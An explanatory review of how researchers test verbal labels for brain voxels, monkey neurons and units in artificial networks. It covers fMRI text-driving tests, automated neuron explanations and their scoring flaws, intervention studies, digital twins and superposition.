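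All of these methods intervene on the input. They can show that text about birthdays changes the activity in a voxel, but not that the activity does anything, such as help the person understand the text. Golbari and colleagues note that brain lesions and brain stimulation give stronger evidence about what an area is necessary for, though such methods aren't designed to show which concept its activity reflects. (In an artificial network, a researcher can change a unit's activation directly.)

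Most of BrainTRACE's results come from editing a picture and recomputing the encoding model's prediction, without showing the edited picture to a person. They therefore show what causes the model's output to change. Suppose that surfers and waves nearly always appear together in the photographs used to fit the model. The model might then predict a response to surfers when the voxel actually responds to waves. Removing the surfer would lower the prediction, so the wrong label would pass the edit test.

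Golbari and colleagues call their method BrainCause and its scores causal scores in the main text and on the project page. In much of the appendix, they call the method BrainTRACE and the scores specificity scores, though they calculate them in the same way. "Specificity" is the better word, because the scores measure how much more a region responds to one set of pictures than to another, or how much more a model predicts it would respond.

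## Explaining units inside artificial networks

When the target is part of an artificial network, a researcher can measure its response exactly and easily test a thousand more inputs. The researcher can also set the target to a chosen value and see how the network's output changes, which GCT can't do to a voxel.

The simplest target is a neuron, which adds up its inputs with fixed weights and passes the total through a simple function. Many neurons are polysemantic, so researchers often explain sparse-autoencoder (SAE) features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the numbers in one layer of a language model as a sum of fixed patterns:

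v ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … (plus a constant)

Here v is the layer's list of numbers, each d is a pattern, called a feature, and each a is the strength of that feature, called its activation. There may be tens of thousands of features, but only a few have a nonzero activation at any moment. In a language model, both neurons and features have an activation for every token (a word or part of a word).

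A wrong label can get a good score even when the measurements are exact, because the score depends on which inputs the researcher tests and on how the responses are combined.

### Predicting activations from the explanation

In the method that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023, GPT-4 reads texts marked with a neuron's activation on each token and writes an explanation. It then gets only the explanation and some texts, and predicts the activation on every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations over all the tokens:

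score = Σ (a − ā)(p − p̄) / √( Σ (a − ā)² × Σ (p − p̄)² )

where a is a real activation, p is a predicted one, and the bars mark averages. OpenAI published explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. Only about 1,700 of them scored 0.8 or higher.

The test uses ten texts for each neuron, five that produce its highest activations and five picked at random. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) show in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* how a wrong label can get a perfect score on such a test. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five top texts all contain "2000", so the label's predictions for them are correct. The test reveals the error only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance of catching the error is about 0.5%.

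### Judging whether a text activates the unit

Predicting a number for every token is slow, so Paulo and colleagues (2024) replaced it with yes-or-no questions. In detection, a language model reads the explanation and a text, and judges whether the text activates the unit. In fuzzing, some of the tokens are marked, and the model judges whether those tokens fit the explanation. The usual score for both is

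balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating texts judged "yes" + share of other texts judged "no")

A model that always answers "yes" gets ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5, however many texts of each kind there are.

These tests also tend to miss labels that are too broad. If the neuron that responds only to "2000" had the label "years", every activating text would fit the label, and most random texts would contain no year. A researcher would have to include texts with other years to expose the error, much as BrainTRACE includes pictures of related concepts.

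### High scores without reading the explanation

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) asked how well a simple rule could do on these tests if it ignored the explanation and the words of the text. Much of the data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores explanations of SAE features and the results of fuzzing tests on them. The main sample was 500 random features of GPT-2 small, with 1,001 stored tests. Chen also sampled 400 of OpenAI's GPT-2 XL neurons.

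| Test | Rule | Rule's score | Language model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, GPT-2 features | "Yes" if the centre token is marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, GPT-2 features | "Yes" if the number of marks is not the usual number for non-activating texts | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, Gemma features | Same counting rule | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Predicted activations, OpenAI neurons | High activation throughout the first five texts, none elsewhere | 0.227 | 0.160 |

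(The fuzzing scores are balanced accuracies, and those in the last row are correlations.)

The first rule works because of how the software prepares the texts. For GPT-2, it cuts a window of 17 tokens around the feature's highest activation, so the most active token is in the centre of 91.3% of activating texts. It then marks the most active tokens in those texts. In the other texts, it marks tokens at positions chosen with a fixed random seed, which almost never include the centre. It also marks more tokens in these texts, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9, so counting the marks works nearly as well. The last rule works because OpenAI's files list the five top texts first.

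Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code. If the marks in the non-activating texts were instead at random positions, the first rule would score 0.880, which isn't reliably better than the language models. The counting rule doesn't depend on the positions, so the evidence for it is stronger.

The language models probably weren't relying on the position of the marks, since they scored well below the rule that uses it. In a smaller sample, Chen found 16 texts per model where the centre rule gave the wrong answer, and the models usually gave the right one. However, the models tended to be more accurate on features where counting the marks worked better, so they may have made some use of the number of marks.

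A model trained on such data is more likely to learn the shortcut. Chen trained a small model to predict which tokens in the Neuronpedia texts activate a feature. A version that never received an explanation reached 83% of the full version's score. The full version's score fell from 0.526 to 0.193 on ordinary passages cut at random points.

Chen also split the correlation score into two parts. Let η² be the share of the variation in real activations that lies between texts, and let η̂² be the same share for the predictions. Then

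score = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

where r_w is the correlation within texts and r_b is the correlation between their averages. A predictor that knew each text's average activation but nothing about its tokens would score exactly η. For the 400 OpenAI neurons, η averaged 0.288, well above GPT-4's 0.160. A model can therefore earn a fairly good score by recognising texts on the right topic, without knowing which words activate the neuron.

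To fix the problem with cropped texts, Chen cut ordinary passages at random points, so a token's position revealed almost nothing about its activation. On these passages, Jev, a commercial model that picks from fixed answer options, scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with explanations shuffled between features. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, scored 0.194 with the right explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so both models were clearly using the explanations.

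These results don't show that the published explanations are bad. Jev scored features higher on the original texts than on the new ones, but ranked them similarly on both (rank correlation 0.732). That comparison covers one scoring model and 49 features, so it could easily miss a modest change in the ranking. Still, a score of 0.84 means little unless the researcher also reports the best score possible without the explanation.

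Chen found a separate problem in delphi, open-source software for running these tests. It used the same random seed to draw the examples for writing an explanation and the examples for testing it. For every feature in the sample, 10 of the 50 test texts had already been used to write the explanation.

### Writing new inputs from the explanation

Another approach, which SASC also uses, is to have a helper model write new inputs that fit the explanation. In a simple version from *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a language model writes five sentences that should activate a feature and five that should not. The explanation passes if the highest activation in each sentence is, on average, greater for the first five. The test ignores the size of the difference, so it can't distinguish a good explanation from a mediocre one.

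Huang and colleagues designed a stricter test, which measures two kinds of error separately:

precision = texts that fit the label and activate the neuron / all texts that fit the label

recall = texts that fit the label and activate the neuron / all texts that activate the neuron

A label that is too broad has low precision, and one that is too narrow has low recall.

The researchers tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 OpenAI neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases covered by each label and put each one in a sentence. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered them. Mean precision was 0.64 and mean recall was 0.50, so on average about a third of the text that fitted a label didn't activate the neuron, and half of the text that activated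 it didn't fit the label. For example, the neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

These were among the best-scoring 0.6% of OpenAI's labels, so the result is serious. The test may be too strict, though, because it counts any activation above zero. OpenAI's method generates labels mainly from a neuron's strongest activations, so a label could describe those well but miss the weak ones. A higher cutoff would probably improve recall, but it would also lower precision.

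Some errors come from ambiguous wording. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". A reader can't tell whether that covers all Italian food or only pizza toppings. Another explanation, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a more formal language, such as a programming language. That would suit a neuron that responds to a spelling pattern, but it is hard to see how a short program could define "food preparation".

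For image networks, Kopf and colleagues introduced a benchmark called CoSy in 2024. A text-to-image model draws pictures of the label, and the researchers run these through the network along with a control set of ordinary photographs. CoSy has two measures. One is the area under the ROC curve, here called AUC, which compares the generated pictures with the control pictures. The other is the mean activation difference:

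MAD = (mean activation on generated pictures − mean activation on control pictures) / standard deviation on control pictures

This has the same form as the explanation score and shares its bias towards narrow labels. AUC can't rise above 1, so it often fails to distinguish between good labels. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) notes that neither measure passes all the sanity checks that other researchers have proposed for such scores. Both measures also depend on the picture generator, which may draw the label badly.

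### Changing the unit

A label can accurately describe what activates a unit without explaining what the unit does in the network. A researcher has to change the unit's activation to investigate what it does.

Huang and colleagues test explanations of neurons by copying activations from one input to another. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001 and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers record a neuron's activation on the first prompt, then run the second prompt with that neuron's activation replaced by the recorded one. If the network relies on the neuron to represent the year, the output should change from 2024 to 2001.

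Huang and colleagues used this method on tasks about numbers, verb tenses and capital cities, usually replacing many neurons at once. They chose the neurons by how well the relevant explanation scored, by how closely the neurons' activations followed the concept, or at random. For most tasks, choosing by explanation score worked no better than choosing at random. It worked somewhat better for numbers, but still far worse than choosing by activations. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best followed the concept accounted for about 80% of the effect. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the output as predicted.

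The failure with single neurons doesn't show that their labels are wrong, because a network can hold the same information in many neurons, and the others may compensate for one that changes. Another of their results suggests that GPT-2 XL spreads information widely. They trained simple classifiers to tell from neuron activations whether a text fitted a label. The classifiers had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.73 with 16 neurons that had similar labels, and 0.69 with 16 random neurons. But ranking neurons by their activations worked much better than ranking them by their explanations, so duplicated information can't be the only reason the explanations did badly.

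*Enhancing Automated Interpretability* tests a feature's effect on text that the model writes freely. The researchers hold the feature at a high value while the model continues short prompts such as "I think". They collect 12 continuations at several strengths, then do the same for two other random features. A second language model reads all three sets and picks the one that matches the explanation. A random guess would be correct a third of the time.

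The study also introduces two ways to write explanations from a feature's effects. The first multiplies the feature's pattern by the matrix that converts the language model's internal numbers into a score for each possible next token. The highest-scoring tokens are those the feature makes more likely. The second raises the feature while the model processes 32 random passages and records which tokens' scores change most. A helper model then summarises the tokens in words.

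Explanations written from the top-activating texts were generally better at predicting what activates a feature, and explanations written from its effects were better at predicting what it does. The gaps were as large as 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the two kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests. One feature that shows the benefit of combining them activates on sentences about business and competition and makes words about war more likely. Together, these two facts suggest that it helps the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither fact explains alone.

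The researchers compared the two kinds of description for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. For 41 features the descriptions were similar, and for 23 the description based on effects was a more general version of the one based on activating text. For another 23 they described different aspects that made sense together. For the remaining 13 they had no clear connection. A single label based on activating text would therefore be incomplete or too specific for about half of these features.

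The study's attempt to revive "dead" features is weaker evidence for the explanations. The researchers activated 576 of 1,850 Gemma-2 2B features that had never seemed to activate. For each feature, they tried 150 sentences written from its description and 1,450 random combinations of the tokens it affects. Only 70 features responded to a written sentence, while 423 responded to a single affected token placed after the start-of-text marker. To show that the descriptions helped, the researchers would need to know how many features the same number of arbitrary tokens would activate.

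### Explaining groups of neurons

If the information is spread over many neurons, it makes sense to explain groups. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated this for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a newer language model than GPT-2 XL. Their method first finds the neurons that contribute to a particular answer. For each one, it estimates how much each earlier token contributed to its activation, and how much the neuron contributes to each likely next token:

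contribution = activation × rate at which the token's score changes with the activation

The method groups neurons with similar patterns of both kinds. Language models then write two descriptions of each group, one of what drives it and one of how it affects the output. As in the method of Bills and colleagues, a model predicts the numbers from each description, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual numbers.

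The researchers first tried this on eight groups that people had already identified in a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Descriptions of what drives the groups had a mean score of 0.779 when written by an expert and 0.774 when written by a language model. For descriptions of the groups' effects, the scores were 0.648 and 0.812. The comparison on effects favours the language model because it scored its own descriptions. The researchers also kept the best of the model's 20 attempts at each description.

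Changing the groups gives better evidence. Arora and colleagues ran the full method on a set of such questions, which produced 64 groups. For the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. When the researchers set the group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero, that probability fell to 52.7%, and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. When they set the group for the first token of a capital city to zero, the model answered "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%, so it still identified the state but no longer went on to name the capital. These changes fit the labels well.

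Most of the 64 groups had little effect on the top answers when the researchers switched them off one at a time. The method also selects only neurons that contribute to the chosen answers, so a label may not hold in other kinds of text.

*ADAG* also casts doubt on methods that look only at short phrases, such as SASC. After the first three layers of Llama, the eight preceding tokens were often not enough to account for a neuron's activation. The researchers repeated some of the analyses on Qwen3 32B, but both models are far behind the strongest current systems, and it is not yet known how well the method works on those.

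### Revising the explanation after each test

Tests of artificial units take little effort, so a program can run one, change the explanation and test it again. MAIA, a system Shaham and colleagues published in 2024, does this with a language model that can read images. The model has tools to find images that activate a unit, generate new ones and edit them, and it chooses which experiment to run next.

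LINE instead uses a fixed loop that starts with ten labels for a unit, five that score well and five chosen at random. A small language model generates a new label from these labels and their scores. A text-to-image model then generates five pictures of the new label, whose score is the unit's mean activation on them. After ten rounds, the language model generates a summary of the three best labels, and LINE returns whichever label scored highest overall. For one unit, the starting labels included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the final label was "weightlifting".

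Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with three other methods on 100 units from each of six image networks. INVERT, like CLIP-Dissect, chooses from a fixed list of concepts. DnD captions cropped parts of the pictures that activate a unit most, then has a language model summarise the captions. The last column of the table gives the correlation, over the whole dataset, between a unit's activation on each picture and a separate model's score for how well that picture matches the label.

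| Method | AUC | MAD | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.024 |
| DnD | 0.76 | 2.06 | 0.041 |

LINE clearly leads on the first two measures, but both resemble what it optimises. It searches for labels whose generated pictures strongly activate the unit, and CoSy then scores those labels on pictures from the same generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its CoSy scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods.

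The lead is much less certain on the correlation, which doesn't use generated pictures. A bug affected DnD's results on two of the six networks, and on the other four DnD averages 0.058 and LINE 0.056. All these correlations are tiny, perhaps partly because the separate model estimates only crudely whether a picture fits a label. But a label can evidently have an AUC near 1 and still account for very little of how a unit's activation varies over ordinary pictures.

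On average, the loop produced about a quarter of the final labels, and the rest came from the starting vocabulary. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the loop may settle on one meaning of a polysemantic unit and keep refining it.

The researchers also edited photographs to remove the labelled object, as BrainTRACE does, but they could measure the unit's response directly. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the activation of the matching unit almost to zero. In other cases, the edit left the object in place or damaged the picture, so a failed test didn't show whether the label was wrong.

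Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, use tests to discard explanations. Their method first drops neurons without a clear preference. It keeps a neuron only if the 99th percentile of its activations is at least ten times the median. It then sorts the top-activating pictures into clusters, picks two labels for each cluster from a fixed list, and generates pictures of each label. The score is

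activation rate = share of generated pictures whose activation exceeds the neuron's top 1% cutoff on ordinary pictures

For one neuron, "curly dense coat" had a rate of 0.98 and "small round beards" only 0.26, although both labels came from the neuron's top pictures. Looking at those pictures alone could not have revealed this difference.

Ji and colleagues report a mean activation rate of 86.3% on the ResNet-50 image network, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect, and describe this as nearly 1.5 times the best earlier method. But they calculate their mean after discarding every label below the original mean, which raises it even if no label improves. Without this step, their method's rate was 72.9%. That is still a clear gain over 57.9%, though part of it may come from leaving out the neurons that are hardest to explain.

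Checking labels and dropping the bad ones is sensible if the aim is a short, reliable list. The activation rate should then be reported with the share of neurons that still have a label, since a method could reach a high rate by labelling only the few neurons that are easiest to explain. Unlike LINE, the method doesn't use failed tests to propose new labels. The two could easily be combined, though the final label would need testing on new pictures, preferably from another image generator.

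### Units that respond when something is missing

Almost all of these methods start from the inputs that activate a unit most. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, show that this can hide half of what a unit does. By their definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation:

activation with the concept < activation without it

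Such a neuron can arise from one positive and one negative connection. Suppose a neuron gets a positive signal from a detector for brown fur and a negative one from a detector for a spaniel's snout. It will be most active on brown dogs that aren't spaniels. The pictures that activate it most might all show Irish setters, and a helper model would probably label it "Irish setter" or "brown fur". The label can't include the spaniel's snout because none of those pictures show one.

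Hesse and colleagues find concepts that suppress a neuron by looking for the inputs that give it the lowest activation. They read the neuron's value before its activation function, because that function often turns all negative values into zero, which makes a suppressed neuron look the same as an idle one.

To check that the low-activation patterns suppress a unit, the researchers pasted a small patch into one corner of each of the 100 pictures that activated the unit most. They did this for every unit in the last main layer of three image networks.

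| Network | Activation with no patch | With a random patch | With a patch from the lowest-activation inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

In VGG19 and ResNet-50, a patch in the corner removed most of the activation, although the rest of the picture was still visible. Random patches had only a small effect, so covering part of the picture can't explain the drop. In ViT-B/16, the corner patch had a much weaker effect. An earlier method produces labels such as "water but not blue". When the researchers pasted in the concepts that follow "not" in these labels, they reduced the activation no more than random patches did. The method chooses those concepts because they don't overlap with the unit's activity in a set of pictures, which doesn't mean that they suppress the unit.

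For several of the ResNet-50 units the researchers examined, the patches that suppressed the unit came from classes closely related to the one it helps to recognise. For example, one unit responds to border collies and is suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another dog breed. These examples are a small selection, but the pattern makes sense for a network that has to tell similar breeds apart.

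The experiment identifies the patches that suppress a unit but doesn't describe them in words. A helper model could summarise these patches as it does top-activating inputs, which would give the unit a second label. The researcher would need to test this label separately, by adding the concept it names to inputs that already activate the unit. Generating pictures of the concept alone wouldn't work, because they might contain nothing that activates the unit, and it would then be inactive whether or not the concept suppresses it.

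An experiment with pictures of skin lesions shows why the absence of a concept can matter in practice. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on data in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant one did. A standard correction discouraged the network from using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign, but the network still used the lack of a patch as evidence of malignancy. It recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch and only 17% of those with one. Penalising the use of either the patch or its absence raised recognition of malignant lesions with a patch to 43%. Adding a patch still made the network miss about half of the malignant lesions it would otherwise have caught, so the researchers' conclusion that this method removes the bias is too strong. They based it on accuracy on pictures without patches, which matched that of a network trained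 on unbiased data.

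## What a passed test shows for a brain and for an artificial network

Some brain studies test labels without new recordings. They use a digital twin, an encoding model accurate enough to stand in for a recorded neuron. Because the twin is an artificial network, its responses can be measured exactly and easily, but the test doesn't measure the neuron itself.

### Hypotheses about single neurons

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, used digital twins to describe single neurons in two visual areas of macaque monkeys. Neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, respond to edges at particular angles. Neurons in V4, a later area, respond to combinations of shape, colour and texture that no standard formula captures. The researchers fitted the twins to recordings of the neurons' firing while the monkeys looked at natural images. They kept the 438 V1 neurons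 and 205 V4 neurons whose twins' predictions correlated above 0.4 with the averaged responses to held-out images.

The procedure for each neuron was:

1. Run 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, through the twin. Take the 15 that excite it most and the 15 that excite it least.
2. Have the language model Gemini 3.0 Pro write a detailed caption for each photograph. From the captions, have it write one hypothesis about what excites the neuron and another about what suppresses it.
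3. Have Gemini turn each hypothesis into 15 varied prompts, and have an image generator, Imagen 4.0, draw a picture from each.
4. Rotate, shift and rescale each picture, and keep the version with the most extreme predicted response.
5. Rank that response among the twin's responses to the ImageNet photographs.

The researchers tested suppression only in neurons active enough at baseline for a drop to be visible. For comparison, they applied the same rotations, shifts and size changes to random photographs. The table shows the percentage of neurons that reached each threshold.

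| Area and test | Neurons | Pictures from the hypothesis | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, above the 95th percentile | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, above the 99th percentile | 205 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, below the 5th percentile | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, above the 95th percentile | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, below the 5th percentile | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% |
| V1, below the 1st percentile | 343 | 47.8% | 4.0% |

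For one V4 neuron, the hypothesis described a high-contrast feature like an eye, and the new pictures showed round, glossy forms with bright highlights. The pictures didn't reflect that the background colour was irrelevant to this neuron, but their predicted responses were still extreme. So a few sentences can be enough to make pictures that strongly excite a twin.

Suppression in V1 was the exception. The percentage of neurons falls only from 56.6% to 47.8% between the 5th and 1st percentiles, so these hypotheses seem either to work very well or to fail completely. Lad and colleagues suggest that so many different pictures can fail to excite a V1 neuron that one description cannot cover them all, and that current models may be poor at describing or drawing exact angles and fine patterns.

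It is unclear whether the comparison with random photographs is fair. The caption of the results table refers to each neuron's best picture, while a figure shows the median over pictures. An unaltered ImageNet photograph has a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th percentile, so the best of 15 would exceed it for 54% of neurons (1 − 0.95¹⁵). The 8.8% for random photographs therefore can't be a best-of-15 score. If both columns use medians, the comparison is fair. If only the hypotheses were scored by their best picture, the random figure should be at least 54% at the 95th percentile and 14% at the 99th. The 84.4% for V4 would still be far above chance, but the 56.6% for V1 suppression would not.

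Comparison with random photographs also can't reveal that a hypothesis is too general. If clear, well-centred objects excite most V4 neurons, pictures generated from nearly any sensible hypothesis will excite a V4 neuron more than random photographs do. A better control would use pictures generated from other neurons' hypotheses, much as GCT compares a driving paragraph with paragraphs written for other voxels. Lad and colleagues partly addressed this problem in a separate analysis, which measured how similar each pair of neurons was in activity and how similar their hypotheses were. The two measures correlated at 0.36 in V4 and 0.23 in V1, so the hypotheses carry some information about how neurons differ.

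The step that rotates the pictures also hides errors about angle. Because it tries every angle, a hypothesis about a horizontal edge should score about as well as one about a vertical edge. The test therefore doesn't check angle, the best-established property of V1 neurons. Lad and colleagues point out that their method rediscovered the importance of edges in V1 without any prior knowledge of neuroscience, which is reassuring, although their prompt asked Gemini to describe orientation and contrast.

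The percentages also leave out neurons whose twins were too inaccurate, which made up 48% of the recorded neurons in V4 and 16% in V1. When these neurons are included in the total, the hypotheses about excitation passed for about half of the recorded neurons in V4 and 81% in V1.

### When one twin chooses the pictures and judges the result

The twin's predictions determined both which photographs each hypothesis was based on and whether the hypothesis passed, so an error in the twin can affect both steps, as in SASC. Suppose that a neuron responds to dark round spots, but its twin also predicts a response to fur. The top photographs will mostly show animals' eyes, and Gemini will write something like "an eye surrounded by fur". The twin will predict a strong response to new pictures of eyes surrounded by fur, so the hypothesis will pass even though the neuron doesn't respond to fur.

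The models in the procedure may also share biases. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the training data of Gemini, Imagen and the network inside the V4 twins overlap heavily with ImageNet. Features common in ImageNet are therefore easy for these models to caption, draw and detect. The researchers argue that shared biases can't explain the whole result, because random photographs shown to the same twin rarely excite it. This comparison shows that the hypotheses contain information about each twin, but it can't show that the twin correctly predicts its neuron's responses.

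Passing the test still tells us something about the neuron, because the twin predicts its real responses to some extent. Suppose that predicted and actual responses follow a joint bell curve with correlation r. A picture with a predicted response z standard deviations above the mean will then have an average actual response of

r × z

standard deviations above the mean. At the twin's 99th percentile, z is 2.33. If r is 0.7, the average actual response is 1.63, which is around the 95th percentile. If r is 0.4, it is 0.93, or around the 82nd. These estimates assume that the twin is as accurate on generated pictures as on natural ones, which may be too optimistic.

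GCT shows how much a model can overestimate driving scores. In S02, the encoding model predicted a positive score for all 17 voxels, with an average of 1.49, nearly six times the measured average. It ranked the voxels more accurately than it predicted the size of their scores. Predicted and measured scores had a correlation of 0.67, though the correlation was much weaker across all three people. The monkey twins may well do better, since they had to meet a stricter accuracy threshold and the recordings come from single neurons.

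New recordings would test the hypothesis on the neuron itself. A monkey could look at the photographs that most strongly activate the twin, pictures generated from the hypothesis, pictures of closely related things and random photographs. If the twin's top photographs don't excite the neuron, the twin is wrong. If they do but the generated pictures don't, either the hypothesis or the image generator has left out something important. The related pictures are needed because strong activation alone is often misleading, as BrainTRACE found.

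Lad and colleagues call direct experimental tests an essential next step. They note that other researchers have already checked digital twins of similar design against living neurons, so many of the hypotheses would probably pass. An easier check would be to use one twin to choose the pictures and another to test the hypothesis, with the second twin built on a different image network and fitted to different recordings of the same neuron. The twins would share fewer errors, though they could still be wrong in the same way.

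The GCT study has another example of selection and judgement that may not be independent. Besides trying to produce the checkerboard pattern in S02 with decoded text, Antonello and colleagues tried to reconstruct it from the responses to one story. They weighted each reading by its similarity to the checkerboard and added the readings up. The total correlated with the checkerboard at 0.67. One description of the method implies that the weights came from the measured responses, in which case noise alone could produce a similar result. With T readings of pure noise from V independently varying voxels, the expected correlation is about

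1 / √(1 + V/T)

or 0.71 when V and T are equal. Another description implies that the weights came from the model's predictions, which would avoid this problem.

### What a scan leaves uncertain

A scan is a much better test of a label for the brain than a digital twin, but it has limits of its own.

The GCT study tested three people, and the labels worked on average in all three. This shows that the method can work, but not how often. If it works in a proportion q of people, the probability that it works in all three is q³. This is above 5% whenever q is more than 0.37, so the results are compatible with a method that fails in most people.

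Each label also describes one person's brain. A claim about human brains in general requires similar labels at matching places in different people. For the three place areas, GCT produced two labels per area in S02 and S03, and four of the six were the same in both. That is encouraging, but these are well-known areas that localizer scans had already found, and agreement could be lower elsewhere.

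Researchers usually take a rise in the BOLD response to mean that neurons are more active and using more oxygen. But in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (2025), Samira Epp and colleagues report voxels where the BOLD response and estimated oxygen use changed in opposite directions. The tissue in these voxels adjusted its oxygen supply by taking a larger or smaller share of the oxygen in the blood, while other voxels relied mainly on changes in blood flow. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2025) suggests in its announcement that future brain maps could show oxygen use directly.

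How common such voxels are is disputed. In *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, other researchers reanalysed the data and found that estimates of oxygen use varied widely between people. Once they allowed for this, they could not reliably classify 77.2% of voxels either way. In the voxels they could classify, rises in the BOLD response mostly matched rises in oxygen use, while falls were less consistent.

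This makes it likely that a rise in the BOLD response during a driving paragraph reflects greater neural activity. But a driving score is the difference between responses to two sets of paragraphs, so it can be positive even if both responses are below the resting level, where the signal is harder to interpret. To check whether they are, researchers would also need to compare the paragraphs with periods of rest.

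A scan also can't show how a response is divided among the neurons in a voxel. If 5% of them respond strongly to food, the voxel's response may look the same as if all of them responded a twentieth as strongly. The label "food preparation" would pass the test in both cases. Antonello and colleagues suggest combining GCT with finer or faster methods, such as electrodes or scans that separate the layers of the cortex. Recordings of single neurons would distinguish the two cases, but they cover much less of the brain.

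Antonello and colleagues warn that GCT works best with text similar to the stories used to fit the encoding model. For S02's GCT stories, which are fairly natural, the correlation between predicted and measured responses averaged 0.24, or 0.63 after correcting for noise. The predictions were much worse for the decoded checkerboard passages, which also failed to produce the pattern reliably.

The poor predictions are reasonable evidence that the encoding model does not work well on unnatural text. The failure to produce the checkerboard is weaker evidence, because GCT stories were meant to raise activity in single voxels, which is easier.

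Careful tests may require unusual text, such as a story about a birthday without guests. An encoding model fitted to ordinary stories may be least accurate on such text, so using it to screen paragraphs could remove the most informative ones. But the scanner measurement doesn't depend on the model, and once researchers have settled on the label, they can write and check the paragraphs without the model.

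**Different models, different labels.** Different encoding models can also suggest different labels for the same voxel. Suppose that food and family always appear together in the podcasts, and that a voxel's response rises by 0.5 when they do. Three models could make identical predictions for the podcasts:

| Model | Weight on food | Weight on family | Predicted rise for someone cooking alone |
|---|---|---|---|
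| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Model A suggests the label "food" and model B the label "family". Testing with a paragraph about someone cooking alone can distinguish between them, but more podcasts of the same kind can't. The existing data can therefore support two labels equally well even if they aren't equally correct. Both labels would be correct if model C were right.

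Antonello and colleagues tested two explanations per voxel in S03, each from a different encoding model. This is the right kind of experiment, although two stories were too few to settle which explanations were correct. The researchers expect the problem to become less severe as encoding models get better and more diverse. But greater diversity may at first produce more rival explanations, and choosing among them will still require text for which they predict different responses.

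### What an exact measurement leaves uncertain

A network unit's activity can be measured exactly, which avoids most of these problems. A claim about one network needs evidence only from that network, but the claim may not apply to a network with different weights.

Even with an accurate label for what activates a unit, a researcher can misjudge the unit's effect on the output. In the simplest case, a unit's contribution to the score of a possible next word is its activation times its outgoing weight. Suppose two units both respond to years with an activation of 2, and their outgoing weights are 0.3 and −0.3. Both would pass every input test for the label "years", but their contributions of 0.6 and −0.6 would cancel, so together they would have no effect on the score. A researcher who switched off only one of them would see a change of 0.6 and might overestimate how much the network relies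 on that unit. In real networks, later layers can complicate a unit's effect further, which may help explain why changing single neurons in GPT-2 XL had so little effect.

The unit may also be the wrong thing to explain. A network can represent more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own combination of activations, which researchers call superposition. In this invented example, two units represent three concepts:

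| Concept in the text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 0 |
| Clock times | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Family | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The label "food" would pass for unit 1 and "clock times" would pass for unit 2. Neither label mentions family, but the two units represent it together. The combination

−0.5 × unit 1 − 0.87 × unit 2

is about 1 for family and −0.5 for the other two concepts. Testing what suppresses each unit, as Lad and colleagues did for neurons, would help here, because unit 2 has its lowest activation for family. With thousands of units and many more concepts, it is much harder to recover the combinations from labels for single units. Sparse autoencoders look for such combinations directly, but the features they find may depend on how researchers train them.

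Lad and colleagues think their results support the view that single neurons are easier to interpret than researchers once thought. One reason they give is that earlier studies tested each neuron with only hundreds or thousands of stimuli and could have missed the best ones, whereas a twin can screen over a million. This is a good argument for testing more inputs. But both units in the table would pass a test of what excites them most, so a high pass rate doesn't show that single units are the best things to explain.

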